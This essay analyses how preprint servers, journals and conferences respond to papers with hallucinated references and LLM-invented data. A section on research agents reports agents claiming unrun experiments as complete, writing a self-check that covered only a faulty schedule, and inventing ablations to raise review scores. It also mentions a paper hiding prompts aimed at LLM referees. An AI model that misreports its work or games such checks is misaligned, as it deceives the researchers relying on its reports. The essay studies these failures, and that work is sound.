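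| European code (ALLEA) | Training, supervision and mentoring | No separate threshold; response proportionate to severity | Sanctions in serious cases, on terms that the institution sets |
| China (paper-mill cases of 2026) | No comparable case | No comparable case | Ten-year funding ban for lead authors, or five years if the paper was unpublished, plus limits on promotion and prizes |

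## What preprint servers do: arXiv's one-year ban and other measures

US officials investigate what a researcher knew before setting a penalty. arXiv's moderators have little evidence besides the paper, and the server received more than 1,300 submissions a day in September 2026. arXiv therefore bases its one-year ban on evidence in the paper, and the ban is equally long whether an author forgot to check an LLM's output or never intended to.

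### The rule that Dietterich announced

Dietterich (2026) set out the ban in five posts on X on 14 May, using the first two to remind authors that everyone who signs a paper "takes full responsibility for all its contents", including any LLM errors. Dietterich attributed this to arXiv's Code of Conduct, but the wording comes from arXiv's moderation policy, which also requires authors to report significant use of text-generating AI. Under the code, people are more generally expected to represent their work honestly and follow arXiv's policies, so an author who breaks the moderation policy also breaks the code.

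According to the other posts, arXiv will ban authors for a year if their paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they left LLM output unchecked. After that, a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" must accept the authors' papers before arXiv will take them. The posts' examples of evidence of unchecked output were hallucinated references, chatbot remarks left in the text, and a note telling the authors to replace illustrative data with their real numbers.

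Some press reports made the rule sound broader than this. Times Higher Education and the German technology site heise presented plagiarised content, biased content, errors and "incorrect references" as grounds for a ban. Dietterich had listed these as things authors are responsible for, but his test for a ban was much narrower. A reference with the wrong year is incorrect, but it cannot prove that anyone left an LLM's output unchecked. Invented references are one of Dietterich's own examples, but a single one may not meet the test, because an author could have copied it from an earlier paper.

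The duty to check LLM output already existed, but the fixed penalty was new, although CERN Courier described the ban as enforcement of existing policy rather than a new rule. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already punished various breaches of its code but had no standard sanction for misusing generative AI until recently, and that it was publicising the sanction to deter authors. Before May, authors could know that they were responsible for an LLM's mistakes, but not that a single mistake could get them banned for a year.

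### From a flag to a ban

A case can begin either when arXiv's standard LLM-detection algorithm picks out a paper for closer scrutiny or when a reader files a Code of Conduct complaint about a paper already on the site. An ordinary complaint may not be enough. When a researcher replied to Dietterich's posts that an earlier complaint about hallucinated references had received an unhelpful response, Dietterich asked whether it had been a Code of Conduct complaint.

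The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that moderators then look for evidence in the paper and that a section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes a ban. heise reported that authors get no prior warning but can appeal. Moderators can decline a paper before it appears. After that, arXiv treats the paper as part of the permanent record, so it normally withdraws an offending paper or adds a comment to its listing instead of deleting it.

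arXiv's moderators do not check reference lists systematically, so its AI detector has a large influence on whose papers they read closely. The Next Web overlooked this when it suggested that arXiv could enforce the rule without a detector, though it was right that the evidence of a violation is visible in the text.

Suppose two authors cite the same nonexistent paper, but only one used an LLM to polish the prose. The detector is more likely to flag that author, who may then be the only one to lose access. Dietterich acknowledged that the detection process and the moderators could be biased, and invited researchers to study the problem.

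A ban also takes more work than a rejection, because a section chair has to confirm the evidence and the author may appeal. Richardson told Times Higher Education that this would probably become onerous even if arXiv pursued only a small fraction of offending papers.

It is hard to tell how many cases arXiv has pursued. A CERN Courier article published two months after the announcement does not give the number of bans, and arXiv's latest annual report covers 2025. Without a count, outsiders cannot compare the bans with the thousands of affected papers that probably reach arXiv each year. They would also need information about the banned authors to judge whether the detector disproportionately flags particular groups.

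### How long the restrictions last

Dietterich's post gave no end date for the peer-review requirement. Nature, heise and The Next Web all reported it as applying to everything the author submitted from then on. On that reading, one hallucinated reference could permanently end a researcher's right to post work before peer review. A post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026) instead described the requirement as a kind of "probation" covering the author's next few papers.

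Sigurðsson's account to CERN Courier in July is much closer to the blog's reading. After the year, the author can ask arXiv for reinstatement. In "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv will then ask for work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference. arXiv typically stops asking for this after three such submissions.

Sigurðsson's version is more reliable than the post on X because it is later and more detailed, and comes from arXiv's scientific director. It also fits the moderation policy, which lets arXiv "in some cases" restrict authors to work that conventional journals have published. The requirement is therefore not automatic and usually not permanent. Sigurðsson did not specify which reasons lead to it, though invented data is presumably more likely to do so than one bad reference.

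A doctoral student who gets one paper accepted each year would need three years on top of the ban to reach three papers, while the head of a large laboratory might do so within months. During those three years, the student could post each paper only after a journal had accepted it.

How long this second stage lasts therefore depends on how productive the author is, which has little to do with fault. Authors with short publication records, who are more likely to have hallucinated references in their papers, would generally wait longest.

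### The ban and arXiv's enforcement page

arXiv's published page on enforcing its Code of Conduct describes a more flexible system. The page does not mention LLMs, a one-year term or the peer-review requirement. It still refers legal problems to Cornell University's lawyers, although arXiv became independent of Cornell on 1 July 2026, so arXiv has probably not revised it since announcing the ban.

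Under the published procedure, a committee of arXiv staff, leaders or advisers decides whether someone has broken the code. The response depends on how severe the violation was, whether it was part of a pattern, where it happened, and whether it was directed at a particular person or group. The last two factors are better suited to judging abusive emails than bad references.

arXiv can respond to a violation by checking the user's identity or flagging the account so that moderators watch it more closely. It can require a replacement for a paper or withdraw it. It can also suspend the right to submit for a set period, or suspend the whole account. arXiv always sends violators a written warning that explains what they did wrong, but it can announce a suspension in the same email.

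A one-year ban fits this list as a suspension of the right to submit. But the published system weighs severity and repetition case by case, while the announced penalty is a year for any first offence that meets the test. An author with one careless paper gets the same initial ban as an author with five. Under the published system, arXiv could respond to a first invented reference by flagging the account and asking for a corrected paper. Under the one-strike rule, arXiv has most of its flexibility at the end of the year, when it decides on what terms the author can return.

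Dietterich's procedure also relies on a section chair to decide, whereas the one on the published page relies on a committee. arXiv may use both, but an author who reads only the page would not learn who will judge the case or what the likely penalty is. arXiv could easily improve the page by adding the test, the usual length of a ban and the conditions for returning.

The page also separates the conduct of users from the acceptance of papers, which the moderation policy covers. Moderators can therefore decline a paper with invented references for poor scholarship without accusing its authors of breaking the code. This lets arXiv turn away an unfit paper even when the evidence against its authors is far from incontrovertible.

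### Peer review first for surveys and position papers

arXiv's other recent measures restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Their main purpose is to ration the moderators' time. In October 2025 the computer science section began to require peer review before it would consider review articles, also called surveys, and position papers, which argue for a point of view. *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's announcement, states that a journal or conference must already have accepted them.

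The AI news site The Decoder reported that authors have to supply proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject the paper without it. arXiv had complained that many of the reviews it received were little more than annotated bibliographies, which LLMs make easy to produce. It described this measure, too, as a change in practice rather than a new rule, because it had never officially accepted such papers and moderators had let them in at their discretion. It may apply the same requirement in other fields if they see a similar rise in submissions.

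A careful author with an unpublished survey now faces the same peer-review condition as some authors returning from a ban. But the survey author can still post ordinary research without peer review, and the condition doesn't imply that they did anything wrong.

arXiv gave no figures to support the survey rule, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested its premise. They used an LLM to sort arXiv papers from 2020 to 2025 into reviews (including position papers) and other research. They then estimated how many were LLM-generated in two ways. One method infers the share in a whole group of papers from the adjectives they use, and the other, the commercial detector Pangram, judges each paper separately. The main analysis used only titles and abstracts.

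Both methods supported arXiv's premise. In 2025 Pangram classed 43.3% of computer science reviews as LLM-generated, against 23.3% of other papers. The adjective method gave 28.2% and 18.9%. But reviews are a small part of the section. Elazar and Antoniak estimated that its LLM-generated papers included 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers, so reviews made up only about 15% of the LLM-generated papers.

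Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time, and that on the raw counts arXiv would do better to ban everything except reviews. The counts show that the rule leaves most LLM-generated papers untouched, but not that it targets the wrong papers, because a restriction should also be judged by how many sound papers it delays. On the Pangram figures, a review is nearly twice as likely as another paper to be LLM-generated, so restricting reviews delays fewer human-written papers per LLM-generated paper than restricting other papers would.

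The study covers only papers that arXiv posted, because Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on rejected submissions but did not get it. If moderators were already rejecting many poor review papers, their workload was heavier than it appears from the posted papers.

A positive result from a detector also does not mean that a paper is bad. When Pangram checked the full text of papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9% of them, which suggests that many authors had used an LLM mainly for the abstract.

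The study's strongest objection is that the policy delays papers in some fields far more than in others. Reviews and position papers make up 49.2% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category but only 2.4% in computer vision. Elazar and Antoniak overstate the effect when they write that arXiv would "censor" nearly half of the first category, since authors can still post these papers after peer review.

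arXiv maintains that ordinary research on the social effects of technology is unaffected. Applying that distinction will be difficult, because papers in this area often combine an argument, a survey of earlier work and new data.

### Endorsement for newcomers

Library Learning Space (2026) reported that on 21 January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Previously, an email address from a reputable institution had been enough. People who have already posted in the relevant section are exempt.

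Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, linked the change to a rise in fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated. He said its main purpose was to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish.

This requirement reflects a judgement about a group, and honest newcomers have to meet it too. A doctoral student whose supervisor posts on arXiv can probably do so with one email, but it is much harder for a researcher at a small institution who knows nobody in the field.

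### Two submissions a month

Under arXiv's newest measure, in force since 1 October 2026, everyone is limited to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at once. Previously, moderators limited unusually prolific authors at their own discretion. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be an obvious practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and that AI has put this limit in doubt. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv works out better practices and improves its moderation tools.

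arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. Dietterich blamed a fairly small proportion of authors who send in many low-quality papers, in a statement quoted by Gault. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv has also noticed more "salami" papers, in which researchers split one study into several articles. These may contain no errors at all, so a ban for unchecked LLM output would not reach them.

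The cap applies to the person who submits the paper, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors take turns submitting. Telescoper was unsure whether new versions of old papers count towards the limit. arXiv's moderation policy applies the monthly cap only to new submissions and limits replacements separately, to one a week after the fifth version.

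Submissions kept rising in the cap's first month. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 1,800 (4%) more than in September, an increase close to the monthly average since March, when submissions first passed 30,000 a month.

One month of data is weak evidence, because submissions might have risen faster without the cap. Total submissions are also a poor measure of whether the cap works. If most people already submitted no more than two papers a month, the cap can barely change the total, but it could still spare moderators the worst of the bulk submissions. The number of support tickets and the share of papers held for review would be more informative.

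The cap and the ban also affect different groups of authors. Bulk submission may be concentrated among a few people, as Dietterich believes, but Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinated references are spread across many. An author who posts one paper a year with one invented reference will never reach the monthly limit, so only a measure that depends on the paper's content, such as rejection or a ban, affects that author.

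Of arXiv's four recent measures, only the ban depends on fault. It needs proof against an individual because it is a punishment. The survey rule, the endorsement rule and the cap need no such proof, but to be fair they should place only a small and reasonably even burden on honest authors. The cap does this best because it treats everyone alike, and an honest author with three finished papers usually has to wait only until the next month to submit the third.

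As an intermediate measure, the moderation policy also lets arXiv ask a particular author to submit even less often than the general limit allows. arXiv could limit someone who has submitted one carelessly checked paper to perhaps one paper every few months, and moderators would read each one closely. This would protect moderators' time without excluding the author for a year.

### Other preprint servers

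Other preprint servers have responded to AI-generated submissions by excluding whole categories of paper, according to Nature. Like arXiv's survey rule, this spares moderators from deciding who was at fault, but it also shuts out careful authors who work on the excluded subjects.

SocArXiv, a social science server hosted on the Open Science Framework (OSF), shows why a small server might prefer general rules. Its volunteer moderators must approve every new paper and every revision. They have no technical means of identifying AI-generated submissions, and their software cannot sort papers by subject for specialist moderators, so every moderator looks at everything that comes in. Proving individual cases of unchecked LLM output would add a great deal to that work. SocArXiv has instead begun to require that the submitting author have an ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers, and its moderators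 have considered accepting fewer subjects.

Brian Nosek, executive director of the Center for Open Science, which runs OSF, told Nature there is "informal evidence" that a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material. If so, limiting individual accounts could reduce moderators' work more than excluding whole subjects would, with less harm to other authors. An identifier such as an ORCID would help a server apply those limits, though not against someone who registers several.

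A ban from arXiv does not bind any other server. Natalie Khalil, founder of Reviewer 3, a company that sells AI-assisted peer review, objected that banned researchers will take their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this was no reason for arXiv to host that work, and called for platforms to work together against faulty references and other bad LLM output. If platforms do so by sharing lists of banned authors, a single decision by arXiv could exclude someone from several servers, including servers whose own rules would have required only a correction.

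## What journals and conferences do: rejection, correction, retraction and bans

An editor who finds an invented reference has more choices than arXiv's moderators. Before publication, the editor can ask the authors about it or reject the manuscript. After publication, the editor can correct the paper, attach a warning called an expression of concern, or retract it. The editor can also inform the authors' employer or refuse their later papers, which affects the authors well beyond the one paper.

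### Before publication

Asking the author about a reference is the easiest step, and the reply is useful evidence. A copy of the cited work settles the matter. If the author explains that a chatbot supplied the reference, the editor knows what else to check. If the author can't say where it came from, the editor has reason to doubt the rest of the reference list.

Rejection protects the journal's readers and leaves no public mark against the author, but the author can send the same manuscript elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes a paper that editors rejected for its use of AI and that the journal *World of Media* later published almost unchanged. A detailed rejection letter helps an honest author fix the reference list, but a dishonest author can use it to see which entries to replace.

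Several publishers now check references at this stage. Frontiers has built its own tool to flag hallucinated references when authors submit. *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了* (2026), from the Chinese science outlet 知识分子, summarises what other publishers told the health news site STAT when the Lancet audit appeared in May 2026. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they had tools for verifying references, while PLOS was still exploring its options. The *Science* journals said they were already running automated checks and had found no fake references in their published papers. That result is reassuring only if the checks are good, since some reference checkers miss many faulty references.

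IOP Publishing, which specialises in physics, also screens submissions for hallucinated references, but people judge the intent and the impact. In *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here's how we're tackling it*, its head of peer review discusses invented references alongside attempts to boost citation counts (Eggleton, 2026). Both put false or useless entries in a reference list, but inflating citation counts is deliberate. Software that finds a bad reference cannot tell the two apart, so IOP is right to leave that judgement to people.

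### What COPE advises

Most large publishers look to COPE for guidance on papers already published. COPE replaced its 2019 retraction guidelines in 2025. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the main reason was systematic problems with peer review, such as paper mills. The guidelines are less suited to cases of author carelessness.

Kristin Inman, an ethics manager at the American Physiological Society, summarizes the criteria for corrections, retractions and expressions of concern in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. A correction suits a small error that does not affect the conclusions or involve misconduct. Retraction requires clear evidence of a serious problem, such as unreliable findings, misrepresentation, fabrication or serious doubts about who is accountable for the research. An expression of concern is for significant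 and credible worries that the editor cannot yet resolve.

A correction suits a paper with one invented reference in a background paragraph, but retraction is more fitting when an invented study supports the main conclusion. COPE also favours retracting a systematic review whose conclusions rely on work that has since been corrected or retracted, and the case for retraction is surely stronger when the work never existed.

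A paper is harder to classify when its experiment is sound but its authors invented half the references. The findings may be reliable, in which case the usual reason for retraction doesn't apply. An editor could still argue that authors who never looked at their references raise serious doubts about accountability, but COPE's criteria don't specify how many bad references are enough to justify retraction on that ground.

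COPE's wording on AI is also too broad. It recommends retraction for "any form of misrepresentation", and its examples include fraud, identity theft and the "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)". Read literally, this covers an author who asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar and forgot to mention it. It would make more sense to retract only when the omission misleads readers about something important, such as who did the analysis. Otherwise a journal could retract an otherwise sound paper for not disclosing help with grammar, yet only correct a paper that disclosed its use of AI and cited a nonexistent study.

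COPE wants editors to publish a retraction as soon as possible once they are convinced that a paper is unreliable, even if the authors do not cooperate. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, whose complaints have led to many retractions, thinks this is too vague and that a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision. COPE set no deadline because some cases take much longer than others. If resolving a credible concern will take several months, COPE recommends publishing an expression of concern in the meantime. The editor may later clear the paper, correct it or retract it, or leave the warning in place permanently if the doubts cannot be settled.

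An editor can usually establish within a day or two whether twenty cited works exist, so an invented reference rarely needs a long investigation. An expression of concern is more useful when the false references raise doubts about the data, which take much longer to check. If it is left in place permanently, it could be worse for a careless author than a correction, because it leaves a suspicion that nobody has confirmed or dismissed.

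COPE returned to the subject on 22 June 2026 with an online forum called "When citation integrity is questioned". According to AcademicJobs' *Understanding the COPE Forum and Its Focus on Citation Practices*, the speakers were Gráinne McNamara of Karger Publishers and Elena Vicario of Frontiers.

Although COPE does not intend retraction as a punishment, a retraction stays on an author's record, and colleagues may assume serious misconduct. The wording of the notice can reduce that harm. Chescheir complained that some notices state only that the journal has retracted the paper. Such a notice is particularly unfair to someone who made a careless mistake, because readers cannot distinguish that author from one who invented data. A notice that explains what went wrong, and whether the authors reported it themselves, is better for both readers and authors.

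### How four journals responded

In July 2026 *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary on immune tissue around the ageing brain after its editors noticed references they could not verify. According to 知识分子, the two authors admitted using Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers into formatted references, which they did not check. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases.

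If that explanation is accurate, the fault was fairly mild. A PubMed number identifies a real paper, so the authors had presumably chosen real works before Copilot garbled the references. A corrected list might have restored the support for their claims. Retraction is still defensible, because a commentary has no data and depends heavily on the literature it cites. The authors had also used generative AI to make a figure, which *PNAS* forbids unless the software is the subject of the research. Because the paper broke two rules, the case does not show what *PNAS* would do about unchecked references alone.

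The *Journal of Medical Ethics* case also involved more than bad references. In May 2026 the journal retracted a paper on biased algorithms in health care whose only author was a high-school student. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Retraction Watch, the student had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified the references. A school student working alone has a strong claim to leniency, but the notice also cited "evidence of peer review manipulation", which the publisher, BMJ Group, declined to explain. COPE treats a manipulated review as a reason for retraction in itself, whoever was responsible.

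The student agreed to the retraction. Leiter (2026) reports in *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* that in July the journal retracted a different article with fake AI-generated references after an article in *Bioethics* exposed it.

Journal editors have the least excuse for false references. In May 2026 the two editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* and their deputy published an editorial in it about academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. The editorial also paraphrased passages from real articles and credited them to invented ones. For example, it attributed text from an article by Melanie Baak and colleagues on solidarity with displaced people to a nonexistent paper by Brendan Cantwell, a higher education researcher. It also listed the Baak article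 under four other people's names.

This is worse than an unnecessary reference in a background paragraph, because it took credit from the people who had done the work. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors for details to verify the references, but their replies did not resolve the concerns. It retracted the editorial on 12 November, as Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reported. Invented references suggest an LLM, but the publisher did not need to prove that one was responsible, because the authors could not support their own references.

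This case shows a weakness in Taylor & Francis's retraction procedure. The publisher says that no individual on its ethics team decides alone to retract an article, and that it makes final decisions "in agreement with a journal's editorial team". That safeguard is sensible in ordinary cases, but here the journal's leading editors were the authors. In such cases, a publisher needs someone outside the journal to take the editors' place in the decision.

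The same conflict of interest arose at *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, which Springer Nature publishes on behalf of Tehran University of Medical Sciences. In November 2025 the journal published an article, with its editor-in-chief as last author, criticising websites where readers comment on published papers. Five of the article's 17 references did not appear to exist, and three others had wrong DOIs or links. One reference credited a nonexistent *Nature* article to Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch.

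The editor-in-chief told Retraction Watch, in *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025), that he had been blind to the submission process and that the two authors who edited the paper last had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes. Their attempt to check makes them look less indifferent than someone who never thought about it. But asking a chatbot is a poor substitute for looking up the references, and it could have introduced the errors it was supposed to catch.

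Six days after publication, the journal added a note saying that the editor-in-chief had become aware of concerns and would take appropriate action after an investigation. Springer Nature called the case complex, partly because an outside body owns the journal. Almost a year later the article had not changed, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference* (2026). COPE's guidance calls for a formal expression of concern when a delay lasts that long, and the brief note only partly served as one.

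The table compares these papers with the mildest case, the *International Dental Journal* article that cited a garbled version of Guillaume Cabanac's preprint.

| Paper | What went wrong | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International Dental Journal* article | One garbled reference, suggested by an LLM | Correction | Two months after the complaint |
| *PNAS* commentary | Most references untraceable after Copilot formatted them; a forbidden AI-made figure | Retraction | Just over nine months after publication |
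| *Journal of Medical Ethics* paper by a student | Unverified references; evidence of manipulated peer review | Retraction | About eight months after publication |
| *Journal of Further and Higher Education* editorial | At least nine of 31 references faulty; real work credited to invented papers | Retraction | About six months after publication |
| *DARU* article | Five of 17 references apparently nonexistent | Editor's note after six days | No correction or retraction after almost a year |

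Two researchers who trusted Copilot to format a list had their work retracted, as did three editors who could not account for their own list. Deliberate manipulation can also lead to retraction. In November 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted a study containing phrases such as "immediately write a positive review", presumably aimed at referees who use LLMs.

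These identical outcomes are acceptable if the only purpose of retraction is to warn readers not to rely on a paper, but they would be unfair as punishments because the faults were so different. A hiring committee, or anyone else who treats a retraction as a penalty, should therefore read the notice before judging the author.

The delays do not match the seriousness of the fault either. Most of the times in the table run from publication, so they include the months before anyone noticed the problem. But the *DARU* journal knew about its references within a week, and other journals have been slow after learning of a problem. Stephen Vainker, a critic of the British Educational Research Association, complains in *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement* that the association took nine months to retract a paper with 21 fake references, though this is only one side of the dispute.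 The Hong Kong fertility article, by contrast, was retracted after about two months, probably because its corresponding author asked for the retraction.

Authors can do much to shorten a case. It can take longer when editors investigate their own papers. A slow response also harms careful researchers, who may cite the paper in the meantime.

### Strict and flexible policies

The *Journal of Science Communication* has one of the strictest policies. It promises to reject, withdraw or retract any manuscript with fabricated references as soon as anyone identifies them, whether before, during or after peer review. The editors describe these actions as "not punitive, but necessary to protect the credibility of the scholarly record".

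Before publication, this rule does the author relatively little harm, since they can correct the list and submit to another journal. After publication, it is much harsher. It treats one false reference in an introduction the same as a list that is mostly invented, although COPE would allow a correction for a small error that leaves the conclusions intact. The journal's editors also count entries that combine details of different real papers as "ghost references". Unless they make an exception for these, an author could lose a published article because an LLM attached the wrong DOI and journal to a study that the author had read.

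Bauchner and Rivara, quoted by Retraction Watch, defend an equally strict rule because authors "incur responsibility for the entire content of that paper". Authors do have that responsibility, but that does not mean every breach deserves the same response. An author is also responsible for a wrong decimal place, which a journal would normally correct unless the error changed the results.

A strict rule does have advantages. Authors know what to expect, and editors do not have to judge how important each reference is, which could favour well-known authors. It also stops authors from treating the reference list as something they can fix later if anyone complains. These are good reasons for a strict rule on submissions, where editors must handle many cases quickly, but they are less persuasive for published papers, because there are fewer of them and the consequences last longer.

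PLOS and Topaz take a more flexible view. The difficulty with a flexible policy is deciding when a correction is good enough.

One paper in a Springer Nature journal shows how hard that can be. In March 2026, Retraction Watch reported that a librarian had found that 12 of the paper's 14 references did not exist. The author submitted replacements, and the latest list had 25 sources, all apparently real. The author told Retraction Watch that only the references had changed and that "all claims remain unchanged".

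Replacing a single wrong reference is reasonable if the author had the right paper in mind, but it is much less convincing when almost the whole list is new. The author apparently made the claims without most of their supposed sources, then looked for real papers that fitted. Some of the claims may be true, but nobody can assume that reading 25 new sources would change nothing in the article. Before accepting such a correction, an editor should ask referees to compare each claim with its new source. If that is too much work, retraction is more honest, and the author can submit a properly researched version later.

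### Telling other people, and refusing later papers

A journal can check whether a reference exists, but it cannot demand an author's drafts or chat history. This is one reason PLOS thinks institutions should judge intent. An editor who suspects something worse than carelessness should therefore tell the author's institution, and can correct or retract the paper in the meantime.

The investigation that a referral starts can damage an author even without a finding of guilt. A referral is therefore hard to justify for one faulty background reference that the author can believably explain. It makes more sense when the author has done the same thing before, refuses to explain, or may also have invented data.

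Journals can also tell researchers when their names appear on invented works. In March 2026, the editor-in-chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed Sarah Richardson, a professor, about a hallucinated citation involving her work. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports the case, and its title suggests that editors rarely do this. Such a message takes little effort, punishes nobody and lets the researcher ask for a correction.

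Refusing an author's future papers is the most severe step a journal can take on its own. The accounts of the *PNAS* and student cases mention no ban, although an editor could reject an author's next manuscript without announcing it. The *Journal of Science Communication* says it will act against the manuscript but sets no period of exclusion for its authors.

The severity of a journal ban depends on who imposes it. Most authors could easily publish elsewhere if a single journal excluded them for a year. A ban from all of a large publisher's journals would be far more serious, especially in a small field where that publisher owns most of the suitable ones. A publisher that wants to impose such bans should state their length and scope in advance and let authors appeal.

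### Conferences and the cost of a missed deadline

Conferences have less time for any of this. They usually have a single submission deadline, referees assess all the papers over the same few weeks, and the organisers announce their decisions together. In much of computer science, conferences matter at least as much as journals for an author's career.

Because conferences run on a fixed timetable, a desk rejection (rejection without peer review) is a harsher penalty than it sounds. A journal editor can return a manuscript and receive a corrected one the same week. If a conference rejects a paper after its deadline, the authors have to wait for another suitable conference or for the same one a year later. The paper may lose almost as much time as it would under arXiv's one-year ban, although its authors can still submit other work. In machine learning, another group may publish the same result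 during the delay. A doctoral student may also need the paper to graduate.

The timetable also makes mistakes hard to reverse. If organisers reject a paper because of a false alarm and discover the error a month later, the referees may already have finished their work. ICLR's procedure for its 2026 meeting was safer than relying on software alone, because people checked the manuscripts that GPTZero had flagged.

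In 2026, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in its field, removed around 100 papers because they contained fake references, according to Downes (2026). Downes quotes the association's explanation: "An author who fabricates a citation commits a serious breach of ethics."

That is plainly true of someone who makes up a source, but much less so of an author who failed to notice that an LLM had made one up. If the 100 papers resembled the conference papers that Xu and colleagues examined, most of them had only one invalid reference, which could not by itself show which kind of author was responsible. Some authors who made the same mistake a year earlier, in 2025, had their papers published in the proceedings of computational linguistics conferences.

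Removing the papers was better than publishing them with false references, but a conference can also demand a corrected list. Authors submit a final, "camera-ready" version of an accepted paper some weeks before publication, and Russinovich and colleagues audited these versions. The invented references they found had therefore survived both peer review and the authors' last chance to revise. Organisers could scan every final version for a few cents, check the suspicious references by hand and refuse to publish a paper until its authors had corrected them.

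Relying on this late check would give authors little reason to verify anything earlier, and referees would waste time on papers with unreliable references. An earlier check with a short deadline would solve much of this problem. Organisers could send authors any confirmed false references soon after submission and allow three days for an explanation and a corrected list. They could then reject papers whose authors do not reply, cannot explain a mostly invented list, or cannot support a central claim without the false source. An author with one bad background reference would spend an afternoon correcting it instead of losing a year to rejection.

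## The serious end: data, results and images invented with an LLM

Anyone can look up a reference, but few readers can check whether an experiment took place. Authors can often replace a nonexistent reference with a real paper that supports the claim, but they usually have nothing to put in place of a nonexistent result. False data therefore tend to do more damage than false references. But the authors responsible for false data range from the forgetful to the thoroughly dishonest.

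### Placeholder numbers

An author who writes up a study before finishing the experiments may ask an LLM to lay out the results section. The LLM fills a table with placeholder numbers, which the author means to replace later. If the author forgets, readers will believe the experiments produced those numbers.

In Dietterich's example, the LLM's note about replacing the figures is still in the paper. This suggests neglect more than deceit, because an author who wanted the figures to pass as real would have deleted the note. A table of invented figures without a note is more worrying, since somebody may have read the note and removed it. But the LLM could have dropped it in a later round of editing, and a co-author who joined at that stage might not have known the figures were placeholders.

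### AI agents that report work they did not do

Research agents are LLM systems that plan a study, write and run the code, and draft the paper with little supervision. An author who submits such a paper may know only what the agent reported about the experiments. Readers will assume that the experiments took place as described.

Papers written by LLM agents often misreport the work behind them. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write papers on 15 open research problems, most of which came from scientists at US national laboratories. An automated judge compared the 135 papers with the agents' code and logs, and failed the 114 that had at least one integrity violation. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, and in 68 the agent reported work as complete that it had not done. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six agents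 passed on none.

The exact failure rate is uncertain because the judge was also GPT-6-Astra. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), another company's model regraded 30 of the papers and passed twice as many as GPT-6-Astra had. Both models ranked the agents in the same order when they were grouped by developer.

Some of these false reports began with ordinary mistakes. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods under two settings but scheduled them under only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments were complete, but the program checked only those on the faulty schedule. The result was a report that 41 of 41 experiments had finished, although four planned ones had never run.

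Other cases look more like invention in response to criticism. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), an AI reviewer criticised a paper for having too few ablation studies, which remove one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes. The writing agent often made some up, and the paper's review score improved.

Most false numbers in agents' papers, however, are real results that have been misreported. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers in the *Into the Unknown* test. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Under the US rule this resembles falsification more than fabrication, because the results are real but the paper misrepresents them. Readers may still be misled into believing that one method achieved another's score, but the error may be easier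 to repair because the correct number may still be in the files.

Careful checking can catch many of these errors. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which a lead agent supervised several others and had instructions to double-check their work. The subordinate agents invented or misstated results five times, and the lead agent caught all five before the final draft. Without such checks, an agent's account of its work is poor evidence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks, although none had passed verification.

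An author might say in defence that they told the agent not to invent anything. The Jr. AI Scientist team tried such an instruction, and the agent still tended to invent results unless it had enough correct information about the experiments. The instruction is good evidence that the author did not want false data, but it also suggests that the author knew the agent might produce some. An author who then compared the main results with the logs was at least not indifferent to that risk.

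### Generated and altered images

An AI-generated diagram can be wrong without misleading readers about what the authors observed. In 2024 a peer-reviewed journal published AI-generated diagrams of a rat with absurdly large genitals. PopSci's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal* quoted the image specialist Elisabeth Bik, who warned that more realistic AI-generated figures had probably already entered the literature.

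A generated microscope image is much more serious, because readers will believe that the cells or materials it shows existed and looked that way. An author who asked for such an image and labelled it as an observation can hardly claim to have misunderstood. In October 2025, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) linked to a report that AI-generated microscopy images were indistinguishable from real ones.

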